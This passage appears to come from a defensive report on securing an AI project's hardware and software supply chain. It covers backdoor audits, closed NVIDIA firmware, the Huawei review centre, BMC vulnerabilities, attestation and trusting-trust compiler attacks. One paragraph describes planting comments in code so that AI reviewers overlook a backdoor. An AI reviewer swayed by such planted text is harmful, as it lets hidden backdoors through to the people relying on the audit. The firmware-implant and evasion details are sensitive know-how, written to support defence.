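If *d* is 83%, Lily's figure for whole releases, the chance falls to about 7%. If the audit would catch only 20% of a rival's backdoors, the chance falls only to about 26%, so the staff have learned almost nothing. For ordinary bugs, auditors can estimate *d* by planting known flaws and seeing how many they find, as DARPA did. They can't confidently do this for a hostile state's backdoors, because they don't know what those look like.

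The rival can also test its backdoor before using it. Lily and most bug finders are public research, so a rival can run them on its own malicious code and discard any version they detect. Only backdoors that passed would then reach the project. The 83% rate comes from backdoors whose authors mostly had no chance to test them against Lily. Kokkonis and colleagues examined five ways to evade Lily and proposed defences. They argue that evasion takes a lot of effort, may not succeed, and exposes the attacker to more risk. That is encouraging against criminals, but a state could make the effort.

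Auditors can also look in the wrong place, as anyone who read only xz's public repository would have done. They need to check the release package, the build scripts and any binary files too, and a count of source lines doesn't include that work.

AI reviewers can also be manipulated through the code they review. CSIS reports that attackers have already used carefully worded text to turn AI defences against their owners. Someone who plants a backdoor could add comments that lead a model to overlook it. Removing comments before the review would help a bit, but names and error messages can contain such text too.

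The project can make it harder for a rival to rehearse against its audit by keeping part of the audit secret. A state that trains frontier models has an advantage here, since it can use a model its rival has never seen and tests it never publishes. The project could also hire a team to write backdoors for its auditors to find, and replace that team regularly so that the auditors don't just learn its habits. The auditors' score would not show how often they would catch a foreign intelligence service's backdoors, but if it were poor, the project would at least know not to rely on the audit.

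## Can a state check GPU software whose source it cannot see?

Auditors can read the source code of PyTorch or Linux, but NVIDIA keeps much of the source code for its GPU software secret. A national AI project that uses NVIDIA's chips has to run this software, and the model's parameters pass through it. A state could get the source code from NVIDIA by contract, force the company to hand it over, analyse the compiled files, or limit what the closed software can reach. Britain tried getting access to source code from the Chinese company Huawei. Matching one product's source code to the software Huawei shipped took about eight years.

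### Open kernel modules and closed firmware

NVIDIA's GPU driver has two main parts. Kernel modules run inside Linux with full control over the machine, and user-space libraries run inside each job and pass the job's requests to the modules.

The kernel modules come in an open version and a closed one. NVIDIA publishes the open version's source code with every driver release and recommends that version for all GPUs that support it. Blackwell GPUs, which followed the Hopper generation, and all later ones work only with the open version. A project can therefore read these modules, compile them itself and fix its own copy. The modules' source code has to come from the same release as the rest of the driver, so the project can't update one without the other.

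PC Gamer's *Nvidia's moved most of the code to firmware before releasing Open-Source Linux* explains that the source NVIDIA publishes is a snapshot of a private code base. An auditor can therefore compare two releases but can't follow each change as it happens, which they could do with PyTorch.

Both versions of the modules use the same user-space libraries. When NVIDIA released the open modules in May 2022, it said that CUDA would stay closed. In *Open Source?*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, the anonymous user cypherpunks2 (2025) listed the main CUDA driver library among those still closed and saw no sign that NVIDIA would consider opening them. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but NVIDIA's current driver documents don't contradict it.

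The firmware is also closed-source. NVIDIA's GPUs since the Turing generation of 2018 contain a GPU System Processor (GSP), a small processor that starts and manages the GPU. According to NVIDIA's *Chapter 27. GSP Firmware*, the GSP takes over work that the driver used to do on the computer's main processor. Its firmware comes with the driver.

Hector Martin, a developer of Linux for Apple computers, examined this firmware in 2022 and found almost 900 functions in it. He concluded that NVIDIA had moved most of its kernel driver into the firmware and made the open modules call it. According to the technical blog threedots.ovh, the main closed kernel module in a driver release from the same period took up 44 megabytes, its open equivalent 6.3 and the GSP firmware 39. These figures exaggerate the move somewhat, because the closed module also contained firmware for other parts of the GPU.

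NVIDIA explains that its open kernel modules depend on the GSP, so a project with Blackwell GPUs can't avoid the GSP firmware. On some older GPUs, a project can switch the firmware off, but only by using the closed kernel modules, so it can choose where closed code runs but can't remove it.

| Component | Where it runs | Source code | What an outside auditor can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open kernel modules | Linux kernel | Published with each release | Read, compile and repair them |
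| User-space driver libraries | Inside the training job | Closed | Analyse the compiled files |
| CUDA mathematics libraries | Inside the job and on the GPU | Mostly closed | Analyse the files and test the results |
| GSP firmware | A small processor inside the GPU | Closed | Analyse the compiled file |

Moving closed code from the kernel to the GPU probably improves security. Malicious code in the kernel could take over the whole server, while an operator can at least try to restrict what the GPU can access. But the GPU holds the model's parameters during training, so the move protects the server better than it protects the model.

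### More than a hundred flaws in one bulletin

On 30 September 2026, NVIDIA disclosed 114 flaws in its GPU driver and in vGPU, its software for sharing one GPU among several virtual machines. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports that 98 were in the driver, including its kernel-level code and firmware. NVIDIA rated 63 of these high severity and 35 medium. Depending on the flaw, an attacker might be able to run code, gain extra privileges, or read or alter data.

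The worst flaw, rated 9.9 out of 10, was in vGPU's Linux software, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026). A training project normally gives each job whole GPUs, so it could leave vGPU out and avoid 16 of the 114 flaws. Some of the others may not matter to a new cluster, because HardverFokusz.hu says the update is for three older GPU generations, though Security NEXT mentions no such limit.

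NVIDIA's May bulletin had listed only 14 flaws. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* says NVIDIA credited several outsiders with finding flaws, including researchers at Seoul National University and the firmware security company Binarly. AI tools may explain part of the increase by September, but so could a large internal review or a change in what NVIDIA counts. NVIDIA also repaired flaws in the driver and vGPU in 2025. heise's *Malicious code gaps in Nvidia GPU drivers closed* lists fixed versions for three series of the Linux driver and reports that no attacks using the flaws were known at the time.

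Isolation changes how much these flaws matter. In the NVIDIA forum post *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, someone responsible for a financial company's air-gapped GPU servers asked whether they had to install the fix for the worst flaw in the May bulletin. An attacker could use that flaw only from code already running on the machine.

For a national AI project, the answer is probably yes. A poisoned Python package would already be running on the machine with only the rights of the job that loaded it, but a driver flaw could give it control of the whole server. Containers don't prevent this, because jobs in separate containers on a server still use the same kernel modules.

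### Britain's ten years of checking Huawei

The main precedent for checking a supplier's closed code is the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which opened in Banbury, England, in November 2010. British telephone companies used Huawei's equipment, and the government wanted people with security clearances to examine it. Huawei owned the centre, but the British intelligence agency GCHQ, and later the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) within it, sponsored the clearances and helped set priorities. From 2014, a senior GCHQ official chaired a board that oversaw the work.

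According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020), HCSEC had 39 staff at the end of 2019. All of them needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services, which typically took six months to get. In 2019 the centre completed 42 evaluations of single products and four of larger systems. Its analysts needed tools that scanned all of the equipment to cover something so complex.

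They found many serious mistakes, including memory errors in code that outsiders could reach, weak cryptography and default passwords. The NCSC did not believe the Chinese state had caused them. But a hostile state that could find the same flaws wouldn't have needed to plant a backdoor, so the NCSC's opinion was only partly reassuring.

A quick review would have missed some of the problems. Huawei's developers had given unsafe functions the names of safe ones, so a tool that searched only for the names of known unsafe functions would not have found them. The NCSC thought some developers might be hiding bad code instead of fixing it. In 2019, while repairing serious flaws that HCSEC had found, Huawei added a command that switched off some of the product's other protections.

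After nine years of this work, the board could offer only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risk. It was satisfied with HCSEC's competence and independence but blamed Huawei's engineering, which produced more faults and versions than the reviewers could follow. Britain's four operators used five versions of the same 5G base station, each with different code.

A review centre for NVIDIA would have an easier job in this respect, since a national AI project could require one driver version on every server. NVIDIA's engineering may also be better than Huawei's was. But each new release would still need a review, and the CUDA libraries contain specialised numerical code that few security analysts understand.

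### Did the reviewers have the right source code?

Reading source code is useful only if the supplier built the installed software from it. A supplier could show inspectors clean source code and ship a file built from different code. To rule this out, inspectors compile the source themselves and compare the result with the shipped file, a test that HCSEC called binary equivalence.

The test is simple if the supplier has a reproducible build, one that gives bit-for-bit the same file whenever the same source is built in the same environment. Otherwise a different compiler version or a recorded time can change the file, and reviewers have to explain each difference. The NCSC wanted repeatable builds, as ITPro's *UK gov* reports, so that HCSEC could make the comparison routinely. Huawei took years to get close:

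| Year | Progress on binary equivalence |
|---|---|
| 2011 | HCSEC's first attempt failed because Huawei had sent only a selection of the source code |
| 2016 | Huawei promised the full source code and the environments in which it built the products |
| 2017 | Huawei apparently began to supply the full code |
| 2018 | HCSEC had matched one product |
| 2019 | HCSEC matched eight product builds |
| 2020 | Another year with eight; Huawei promised matching builds for all its official carrier releases in Britain from December |

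For about six years, the reviewers were apparently reading incomplete source code. Even in 2019, the board called each match a "bespoke project" rather than a normal result of Huawei's build process, so the NCSC doubted that it would last. The 2020 results met the NCSC's expectations, but the board still saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software that year (*Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*, 2021).

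A state that negotiates with NVIDIA should therefore ask for the source code, the compilers, the settings and every other input to the build, along with the right to repeat the build on its own machines. Even if the result matches the software NVIDIA supplies, the state would still have to check the compiler itself. It should insist on these terms before it buys the GPUs, because it will have less bargaining power afterwards.

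The supplier can also slow a review without openly refusing anything. In 2019, Huawei was late with five of 30 hardware requests and three of 27 software requests, and one delay held up an evaluation. In 2020, it was late with six of nine hardware requests. The board saw no lasting effect on the work, but even a few weeks' delay would matter to a project in a race.

Reviewers have to tell the supplier about flaws so that it can repair them. That would be risky if the supplier's government were a rival, because that government might learn about the flaws too. HCSEC normally reported each flaw to the NCSC, the affected telephone companies and Huawei at the same time. For flaws of national importance, it could keep the details from Huawei until Britain had dealt with the danger, and it did so in 2019.

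### NVIDIA's own government and everyone else

The United States is in a much better position to inspect NVIDIA's software than any other country. It could make source access a condition of buying GPUs for the project and, if NVIDIA refused, pass a law requiring it. Its inspectors could work on NVIDIA's own build machines, which would avoid the problem Huawei had when it sent a partial copy abroad. They could also ask the programmers what an odd piece of code was for.

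A government that compelled NVIDIA to hand over its source code would not get everything at once. Martin thought that patents and licences might explain why NVIDIA had kept so much in firmware. If other companies own some of the code, the government would have to deal with them too. NVIDIA would also have good reasons to object, since a rival could steal any additional copy of the code. Having a security-cleared team review the code inside the company seems better.

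A foreign buyer's main bargaining power is the business it can offer. Several large British telephone companies bought from Huawei, which probably helped persuade Huawei to host a review centre. A country that wants a few thousand GPUs, while other customers are waiting for them, can't expect NVIDIA to do the same.

The foreign buyer also has to worry about the United States, whose power over NVIDIA would help it inspect the code but could equally help it add a backdoor or stop the updates. A Chinese laboratory could not rule out either risk even if it trusted every engineer at NVIDIA.

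China raised this suspicion publicly in 2025, when it questioned NVIDIA about alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip made for the Chinese market. NVIDIA denied that the chip had any. Neither statement is very convincing without technical evidence, because China has pushed its firms towards domestic chips and NVIDIA wanted to keep selling its own. China could prove its suspicion by revealing a single backdoor that independent engineers could reproduce, but NVIDIA can't prove that none exists. If it opened the firmware and the chip's design to inspectors, they would face all of HCSEC's difficulties as well as those of inspecting a physical chip.

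A third country can also disrupt the arrangement. In May 2019, the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts trade with listed companies. The restrictions also covered HCSEC because it was part of Huawei's British company, and its staff had trouble getting some testing equipment. Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre to a separate company in November 2020 to keep it working.

Huawei meanwhile replaced American components in its products, and the reviewers had to examine the new hardware. After the United States tightened its rules in May 2020, the NCSC feared that it could no longer give enough assurance about some products and told operators to stop buying them. Britain announced in July 2020 that operators would have to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by 2027. Much of what Britain had learned about Huawei's products over ten years would not apply to a redesigned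 range.

### Analysing the compiled files

A state without the source code can still study the compiled files. A disassembler turns them back into processor instructions, and a decompiler can reconstruct something like the original source. The reconstruction lacks the programmer's comments and usually most of the names, so an analyst may have to work out that an unnamed function manages memory before checking whether it does so safely.

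The 2022 version of the GSP firmware shows how much work this could be. In threedots.ovh's listing, the main block of executable code took up about 9.7 megabytes. At two to four bytes an instruction, that is between 2.4 and 4.9 million instructions. Suppose that an analyst can understand 200 an hour and works 1,800 hours a year. One reading would take

2.4 million ÷ 200 ÷ 1,800 ≈ 7 years

at the low end and about 14 years at the high end. The speed is a guess, and the current firmware may be much bigger. Even so, 20 good analysts might get through something of this size in a year, and most of the code was common to several GPU generations. The CUDA libraries are much larger and would take far longer.

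Analysts can be selective about which parts of a file they read. They can compare two versions and concentrate on the functions that changed, or begin with the functions that the open kernel modules call. The modules' source code shows the requests they send to the firmware and the replies they are written to handle.

AI can take over some of the tedious work by suggesting names for functions, summarising them and picking out suspicious ones. Its reliability on closed GPU firmware is less clear. The best-known evidence for AI bug-finding, from DARPA's competition and Anthropic's scan, comes from open-source code. GSP firmware runs on a processor inside the GPU, so a testing team would have to send it inputs through the driver or build an emulator, a program that imitates that processor. A state should test its AI tools on compiled files with known flaws before relying on success rates measured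 on source code.

A state that finds a flaw may still be unable to fix it. The firmware file has separate signatures for different GPU families, which suggests that each GPU checks the signature before it runs the code. If so, the state can't install its own corrected firmware without NVIDIA's signing key. It would have to ask NVIDIA for a fix or stop using the affected function, if the GPU works without it.

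### Confining what nobody has checked

The project can also assume that the closed software is hostile and limit the damage it could do. The software needs access to the model's parameters because it multiplies them, but the project can block the routes by which the software could send them out.

On the server, a hardware unit called an IOMMU restricts which parts of main memory the GPU can read or change. The open kernel modules and Linux set those restrictions, so auditors can check the code that does it. Some features that speed up training work against this confinement. GPUDirect Storage, which NVIDIA lists among the functions that need the open modules, moves data directly between the GPU and storage, bypassing main memory. GPUs in a training cluster also have to exchange data with one another, so the IOMMU can't cut them off from the network, and the project has to put its strictest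 barrier around the whole cluster.

That should make theft hard even if NVIDIA's software contains a backdoor, but the software could still make small mistakes in its multiplications.

The project can look for such mistakes without reading the code. In the 1970s, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a cheap way to check a matrix multiplication. Suppose that the GPU claims that *A* × *B* = *C*. The checker picks a random list of zeros and ones, *r*, and tests whether

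*A* × (*B* × *r*) = *C* × *r*.

If *C* is wrong, one test misses the error at most half the time, and 20 independent tests miss it at most about once in a million. For matrices with 8,192 rows and columns, the original multiplication takes about 1.1 trillion arithmetic operations. Each test takes about 400 million, so all 20 together add less than 1%.

A project could run these tests on ordinary processors from another company, choosing multiplications at random so that the closed software can't predict which ones will be checked. But GPUs round their results, so the checker has to allow small differences, and a saboteur could keep the errors small enough to pass. The checker also depends on NVIDIA's software to deliver the matrices. A sophisticated backdoor could deliver correct ones while it continued the training with others, although it would have to do the extra work without causing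 a noticeable delay.

Building the checks into a frontier run would take engineering time and slow the training somewhat. But a foreign buyer can do this without NVIDIA's source code or cooperation, and can prepare the checks while the GPUs are still on order.

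## What runs beneath the operating system, and who can inspect it?

A project could audit Linux and every library above it and still miss much of the code in its servers. One rack of current NVIDIA servers holds roughly 26 different firmware images, written by several companies, mostly without published source code. An attacker gains the most control by compromising the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the server's board that works even when the server is off. Attackers have hidden code in BMCs, and server makers have struggled to fix the flaws that make this possible.

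### The small computers inside a server

When a server starts, its boot firmware (often called the BIOS or UEFI) runs first. It sets up the memory and processors and then loads Linux, so whoever controls the firmware can change Linux before Linux's own protections take effect.

Network cards have their own processors and firmware. During training, they carry the data that GPUs exchange, and a malicious card could copy or alter it. A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with a general-purpose processor that runs its own operating system. NVIDIA's BlueField DPU also has its own BMC and another controller called the CEC. NVIDIA's *CEC and BMC Firmware Operations* explains how to update both.

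A solid-state drive's firmware finds the data the server requests, so malicious firmware could return a different file from the one staff saved. Network switches are computers too, with their own boot firmware and baseboard management controllers (BMCs). The controllers for power and cooling can't read the model, but they could turn off a rack or let it overheat.

### What a BMC can do

Staff can't connect a screen and keyboard to each of thousands of servers, so they manage them remotely through baseboard management controllers (BMCs). An administrator can use a BMC to turn a server on or off, see its screen, type commands, start it from a disk image elsewhere on the network, install an operating system and replace firmware. An attacker who logs in as the administrator can do the same. Starting the server from another disk image would get around the installed system's passwords, but it would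 also interrupt the training job, which staff would probably notice.

The operating system can't monitor what the baseboard management controller (BMC) is doing because the BMC has its own processor, memory and storage chip, and usually its own network port. Linux can request information from it, such as temperatures, but the BMC's software generates the replies. Security programs on the server monitor Linux and the programs running on it.

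Reinstalling Linux rewrites the server's drives but not the BMC's storage chip. Attackers repeatedly destroyed data with iLOBleed, a malicious program they put into the firmware of HPE's iLO 4 controllers. According to Ars Technica's *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware*, it survived both reinstallation and new hard drives and then wiped the disks again. Four years earlier, HP had fixed the flaw that the attackers used, but the victims had not installed the fix. Even a firmware update may not remove an implant if the infected BMC carries out the update, because the BMC can report success without changing anything. Staff may have to rewrite the chip directly or replace the board.

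Compromised firmware is a particular problem for a project that rents servers or takes them over from a company. In 2019, the firmware security company Eclypsium showed that a cloud customer could leave an implant in a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) that would still be there when the next customer used the server.

A BMC with its own network port may also connect an otherwise sealed cluster to the outside. If the project cuts the servers' outside connections but leaves the management network connected, an implant could use that network to send data out or receive instructions.

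### One supplier's flaw in many companies' servers

AMI, an American company, writes BMC firmware called MegaRAC, which server makers adapt and ship in their own products. In March 2025, Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* disclosed a flaw in it, CVE-2024-54085. Anyone who could reach the BMC's management interface could bypass the login and take control. Eclypsium gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and warned that an attacker could install malware, damage hardware or keep servers restarting indefinitely. The flaw resembled one from 2023 that AMI had fixed, and Eclypsium could not tell whether the new one came from an incomplete fix or some other change.

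Few server makers write their own firmware, so many use AMI's. Eclypsium expected the flaw to affect more than a dozen manufacturers. SecurityWeek names NVIDIA, Huawei and Inspur among the makers whose devices contain AMI's BMC software, so American and Chinese projects could both depend on the same supplier. Eclypsium had not confirmed the flaw in those three makers' products. Dell's servers were not affected because they use Dell's own controller.

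Patches arrived slowly because AMI could not send them directly to the servers' owners. It gave the fix to the server makers, and each had to build and test it for its own boards. Customers then had to take their servers out of service to install it. AMI released its fix on 11 March. Network World reported that HPE patched the Cray XD670, a server for AI and scientific computing, on 20 March, while Lenovo apparently took until 17 April. Eclypsium published the technical details about a week after AMI's fix, so for roughly a month attackers could read how to exploit Lenovo servers that nobody could yet patch.

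On 25 June, CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* says no BMC flaw had been on the list before. According to NIST, the American standards agency, federal agencies had until 16 July, more than four months after the disclosure, to fix the flaw or stop using the affected products. CISA gave no details of the attacks, so the listing does not show that anyone used the flaw against an AI company.

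It is also unclear how many servers an outsider could have reached. Eclypsium found about 1,000 possibly vulnerable systems on the public internet. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* found 4,110 that seemed to run MegaRAC, but Censys could not tell which versions they had. A careful national project would keep its BMCs off the internet, so these counts are a better guide to the risk for ordinary data centres than for such a project.

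### Supermicro's three attempts at one fix

Supermicro makes many of the servers that hold GPUs. NVIDIA's offensive security team found a flaw in how Supermicro's BMCs checked new firmware, and Supermicro fixed it in January 2025. An attacker who already had administrator access to the BMC could have used the flaw to install malicious firmware permanently.

In *Broken Trust*, Ivanov (2025) describes how his team at the security company Binarly got around the fix and found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products. Supermicro issued new fixes, and the team got around those as well. The third set, in January 2026, worked. According to *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026), the repair had taken more than a year and three full rounds of updates.

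Supermicro had already been signing its firmware, but the signature check used information inside the uploaded file to determine which parts the signature covered. One of the affected boards also had a hardware "root of trust", which is meant to stop altered firmware from starting. The root of trust checked only the program that loads the BMC's operating system, so Binarly's altered operating system still ran.

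The third repair also left a weakness. On one board, Supermicro put the new checks in the BMC's ordinary operating system rather than in its more protected environment. Ivanov warns that an attacker with full control of the BMC could therefore bypass them.

Large buyers have started to inspect this firmware themselves. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* credits the red team at CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPU servers, with finding another BMC flaw. An attacker would again need administrator rights to exploit it, but those may be easy to get.

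### The problem grew in 2026

In May 2026, researchers at the Israeli security company Lava found 36,872 BMCs that answered from the public internet. Two-thirds would give a stranger data that could be used to guess a password, according to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026). The weakness is in the design of IPMI 2.0, a common protocol for managing servers, so no patch can remove it. About a third of the passwords were guessable from public word lists or the makers' factory formats. Two of the servers Lava tested belonged to an American company that rents out GPU servers, and both still had factory passwords.

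At the DEF CON conference in August, HD Moore, a co-founder of the security company runZero, presented 123 flaws in baseboard management controllers (BMCs) from eight vendors, most of them still unpatched. Kerner reports in *Out of band, out of mind* that an attacker could previously have entered about 12% of the BMCs on runZero customers' internal networks without cracking a password. Moore's flaws raised that share to about one in three. Those networks are not a random sample, and a national AI project should be better run than most of them. But a state's hackers could have found the same flaws before Moore did.

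### A separate management network

The simplest protection is a management network that only a few administrators can reach. Cloudflare, which runs a large content-delivery network, keeps its management networks off the internet and lets staff reach each one only from inside the data centre it serves. Such a network would have blocked attacks on MegaRAC from outside the network.

Many servers let the baseboard management controller (BMC) share a network port with the main system, and Moore says that after a configuration error, the BMC can appear on whatever network that port connects to. The project should therefore buy boards with separate ports and regularly search its ordinary networks for BMCs.

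Eclypsium says an attacker could also exploit the MegaRAC flaw from the server itself, over the internal link between the main system and the BMC. Someone who took control of one server through a poisoned Python package might then infect its BMC and use it to attack other BMCs across the management network. BMCs rarely need to contact each other, so administrators should block them from doing so.

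### Signed updates and attestation

A baseboard management controller (BMC) checks the manufacturer's signature on an update before installing it. If the check works, it blocks firmware from outsiders, but Supermicro's check did not work for over a year. Even a working check does not block firmware that an attacker altered on the manufacturer's build machine, because the manufacturer then signs the altered version. Attackers tampered with SolarWinds' software in this way.

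The signatures on old versions also remain valid, so an attacker may be able to reinstall a genuine version with a known flaw. Makers therefore add rules against installing older versions, but these rules vary even within one rack. NVIDIA's *GB200 NVL Update Examples* says administrators must set a special option to install older firmware on a compute tray, while switch trays allow it by default.

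Measured boot keeps a record of what the server loads. Each program calculates the hash of the next one before starting it, and sends the hash to a protected register in a security chip such as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The chip never simply stores the hash it receives. It calculates

new value = SHA-256(old value followed by the next program's hash).

If somebody changes one program, the final value changes too, and later programs can't set the register back to the expected value without restarting the server.

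Remote attestation lets another machine check this record. The checking machine sends a random number, and the security chip signs it together with the register's value. The random number prevents an infected server from reusing an answer signed before it was infected. The checking machine then compares the value with a reference list. NVIDIA supplies signed reference files with its rack firmware, though NVIDIA's *Multi-Node System Software Stack Package Contents* lists none for the power shelves.

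A matching value identifies the firmware that started, but it doesn't show that the firmware is secure. An untouched copy of a vulnerable MegaRAC version would match its reference value. Measured boot also records only what happened at startup, so the record wouldn't reveal an attacker who entered a running BMC through a flaw and stayed in its memory.

### Hardware roots of trust and open firmware

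No earlier program can measure the one that takes the first measurement, so a hardware root of trust keeps that program in read-only memory, either in a separate chip or in part of a larger one. NVIDIA places separate root-of-trust chips beside the main processors and management controllers in its racks.

Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that chip makers can build into their own processors. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced it in 2022. A state can read the design and firmware, which it can't do with a proprietary root of trust, but it would still have to confirm that the factory built the chip to that design. If auditors find a mistake in the read-only program after manufacture, the maker can't correct it with an update.

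The BMC's software can also be open source. OpenBMC is shared software based on Linux, and Supermicro's newest servers use it. An AI project could read its code and build its own fix instead of waiting for AMI and then the server maker to release one, as it must with AMI's firmware. The server maker would still have to let the project install firmware that the project had signed itself.

But OpenBMC has had serious flaws even though its source code is public. Some of Moore's findings were in OpenBMC, and *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) reports critical flaws that let attackers bypass the login or gain extra rights. IBM's *Security Bulletin* describes another that let a read-only account make itself an administrator. OpenBMC could also repeat AMI's problem, since one mistake in shared code can reach every maker that uses it. Unlike with AMI's code, though, a state's own engineers can search OpenBMC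 for such mistakes without asking anyone.

### Counting the firmware in one rack

NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 rack has 72 GPUs. NVIDIA's *Appendix B* lists 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs, four ConnectX-8 network cards, one BlueField-3 DPU, nine drives and a TPM. The count below starts with the firmware in NVIDIA's release 1.0.6 for this rack and adds firmware for devices the release omits. It assumes one supplier for each kind of part and counts each firmware image once, however many devices use it.

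| Part of the rack | Different firmware images | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Compute trays | BMC, second management controller, boot firmware, GPU, root-of-trust chip, two programmable logic chips, ConnectX-8 and its management component, BlueField-3 | 10 |
| Switch trays | Switch chip, BMC, boot firmware, four programmable logic chips | 7 |
| Power shelves | Power supply, shelf controller | 2 |
| Devices missing from the release | Two models of compute-tray drive, switch-tray drive, TPM, BlueField's BMC and CEC, optical transceivers | 7 |
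| Total | | 26 |

The total is approximate, with a reasonable range of 25 to 30. It leaves out cooling controllers, which NVIDIA's release does not cover, and uses an inventory of the older GB200 rack to fill in the missing switch-tray devices.

There are far more installed copies than distinct images. The GB200's inventory has 23 entries for one compute tray, though a few are settings rather than programs. Adding the GB300's five network cards, nine drives and TPM gives 38, or 684 across 18 trays, not counting the switches and power shelves. Auditors only have to read each image once, but attestation software has to check every copy.

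NVIDIA's own bill of materials, in *DGX GBx00_Bx00_SPOD_NMC 2.3.1* (2026), would not be enough to plan the audit. It lists 11 firmware entries for the GB300, including power parts from two alternative suppliers, but omits the GPUs, drives and root-of-trust chips.

### Who could read it all?

No single company can supply all the source code. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.05.1* shows that even one NVIDIA server contains firmware for parts from Broadcom, Intel, Micron, SK hynix, Delta and LiteON. The United States could compel the American companies on that list to open their code, but SK hynix is South Korean, and Delta and LiteON are Taiwanese. Other countries would have to negotiate with nearly all of these companies.

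As with GPU firmware, analysts can work from the compiled files. NVIDIA says its offensive security team did this with a BMC package common in modern data centres, found 18 flaws and wrote working attacks for nine of them. Reviewing all 26 images once would take 26 analyst-years if four analysts spent three months on each. Three months is a guess, and a BMC that runs a whole Linux system would take much longer to review than a power supply.

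Later inspections should be shorter than the first, because some of the firmware may not have changed. NVIDIA's *DGX GB300 Previous Releases* shows that between versions 1.0.1 and 1.0.6, NVIDIA changed the firmware for the GPUs, both kinds of network card and the switch trays' baseboard management controller (BMC). It also changed the compute trays' boot firmware and the switches' operating system. The firmware for the root-of-trust chips and the compute trays' BMC stayed the same, as did the power firmware.

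A project that can't inspect everything should first inspect the GPUs, network cards, DPUs, BMCs and boot firmware, because these can read the model or control a server. It can protect itself from the drives with less work than inspecting them by having the server encrypt and authenticate files before saving them. A malicious drive could then lose a file or return an old copy, but it could not read the model or change it unnoticed.

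## Can the tools that build the software be trusted?

Auditors who read source code assume that the compiler, the program that turns it into machine instructions, adds nothing of its own. A malicious compiler can put a backdoor into a program whose source is clean. In a trusting-trust attack, the compiler also copies its malicious code into every later version of itself, so rebuilding the compiler doesn't remove it. Researchers have a good test for this attack, and it works on large open-source compilers. A state can't apply the test to NVIDIA's closed GPU tools without their source code.

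### How a compromise survives in clean source

Two US Air Force researchers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, described the danger in 1974 while studying the Multics operating system. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, made it famous in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), using the Unix compiler for the C programming language as his example.

The C compiler is written in C, so programmers make a new version by compiling its source with the existing one. Thompson used a harmless example to show that a compiler can preserve information after it has been removed from the source. C programmers write \v for a character called the vertical tab. A compiler that doesn't yet support \v will reject any source that uses it, so the programmer adding support starts by writing the character's number, 11, in the compiler's source. Once the new version is installed, the programmer can replace the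 11 with \v. The installed compiler translates \v to 11, and so will every later version, although the number no longer appears in the source.

A backdoor can persist in the same way:

1. The attacker adds two pieces of malicious code to the compiler's source. One puts a secret password into the Unix login program whenever the compiler builds it. The other puts both pieces into the compiler whenever the compiler builds itself.
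2. The attacker compiles this source and installs the result.
3. The attacker deletes the malicious code from the source.
4. Somebody later builds a new compiler from the clean source, and the installed compiler puts both pieces back.

Reading the source code of the compiler and the login program would then not reveal the attack. Thompson tried it on another group at Bell Labs, where he worked. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) reports that the group never noticed. Thompson had also altered the disassembler, the tool that would have let the group examine the compiled code.

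The attack is fragile because the malicious code has to recognise the compiler's source code, which programmers keep changing. If it fails to recognise a new version, that version will not contain the malicious code. An attacker can reduce this risk by using several patterns to recognise the source, or by breaking in again. Wheeler (2010) warned in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that a government could assign hundreds of experts to such attacks for decades. No government is publicly known to have done so, but a successful attack would be unusually hard to discover.

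### Compiling the compiler twice

Diverse double-compiling uses a second, independent compiler to test whether a suspect compiler matches its source code. Henry Spencer proposed it in an internet post in 1998, and David Wheeler later worked out the conditions it requires and proved that it works under them.

Call the suspect compiler A, its source S and the second compiler T. The test has three steps:

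1. T compiles S, which produces a new compiler.
2. The new compiler compiles S again.
3. The testers compare the final output with A, bit for bit.

The compiler from step 1 will normally differ from A, because T translates code in its own way. But if A is clean, both do what S specifies, so they should produce identical files when they compile the same source.

A toy example shows why this catches the attack. Suppose S contains three instructions: READ, TRANSLATE and WRITE. According to S, compiler A should turn them into the numbers 1, 2 and 3. T turns them into 10, 20 and 30, and the computer can run either set. A clean copy of A is therefore 1 2 3. An infected copy is 1 2 3 99, where 99 is malicious code that adds another 99 whenever the compiler builds S.

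| Step | If A is clean | If A is infected |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect copy of A | 1 2 3 | 1 2 3 99 |
| A compiles S | 1 2 3 | 1 2 3 99 |
| T compiles S | 10 20 30 | 10 20 30 |
| The result compiles S again | 1 2 3 | 1 2 3 |
| Final output compared with A | Same | Different |

In the second row, both copies of A reproduce themselves exactly. Many compiler developers check for this to find mistakes, but the check can't detect this attack. T doesn't add the 99, so the last compilation produces a clean A.

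Often a different compiler, such as an older version, built A. The testers then need the source of that parent compiler too. If *c*(*s*, *x*) means the file that compiler *x* produces from source *s*, they compare A with

*c*(S, *c*(P, T)),

where P is the parent's source. In the toy example, P and S are the same.

For the test to work, T must handle the parent's source correctly, including any non-standard features of the language. The compilers that the test builds must be deterministic, meaning they always give the same output for the same input. The computers and the program that compares the files must be trustworthy. T can be malicious in other ways, but it must not contain malicious code that affects this test. If T also added a 99 when it compiled S, the final output would be 1 2 3 99, and the infected copy would pass.

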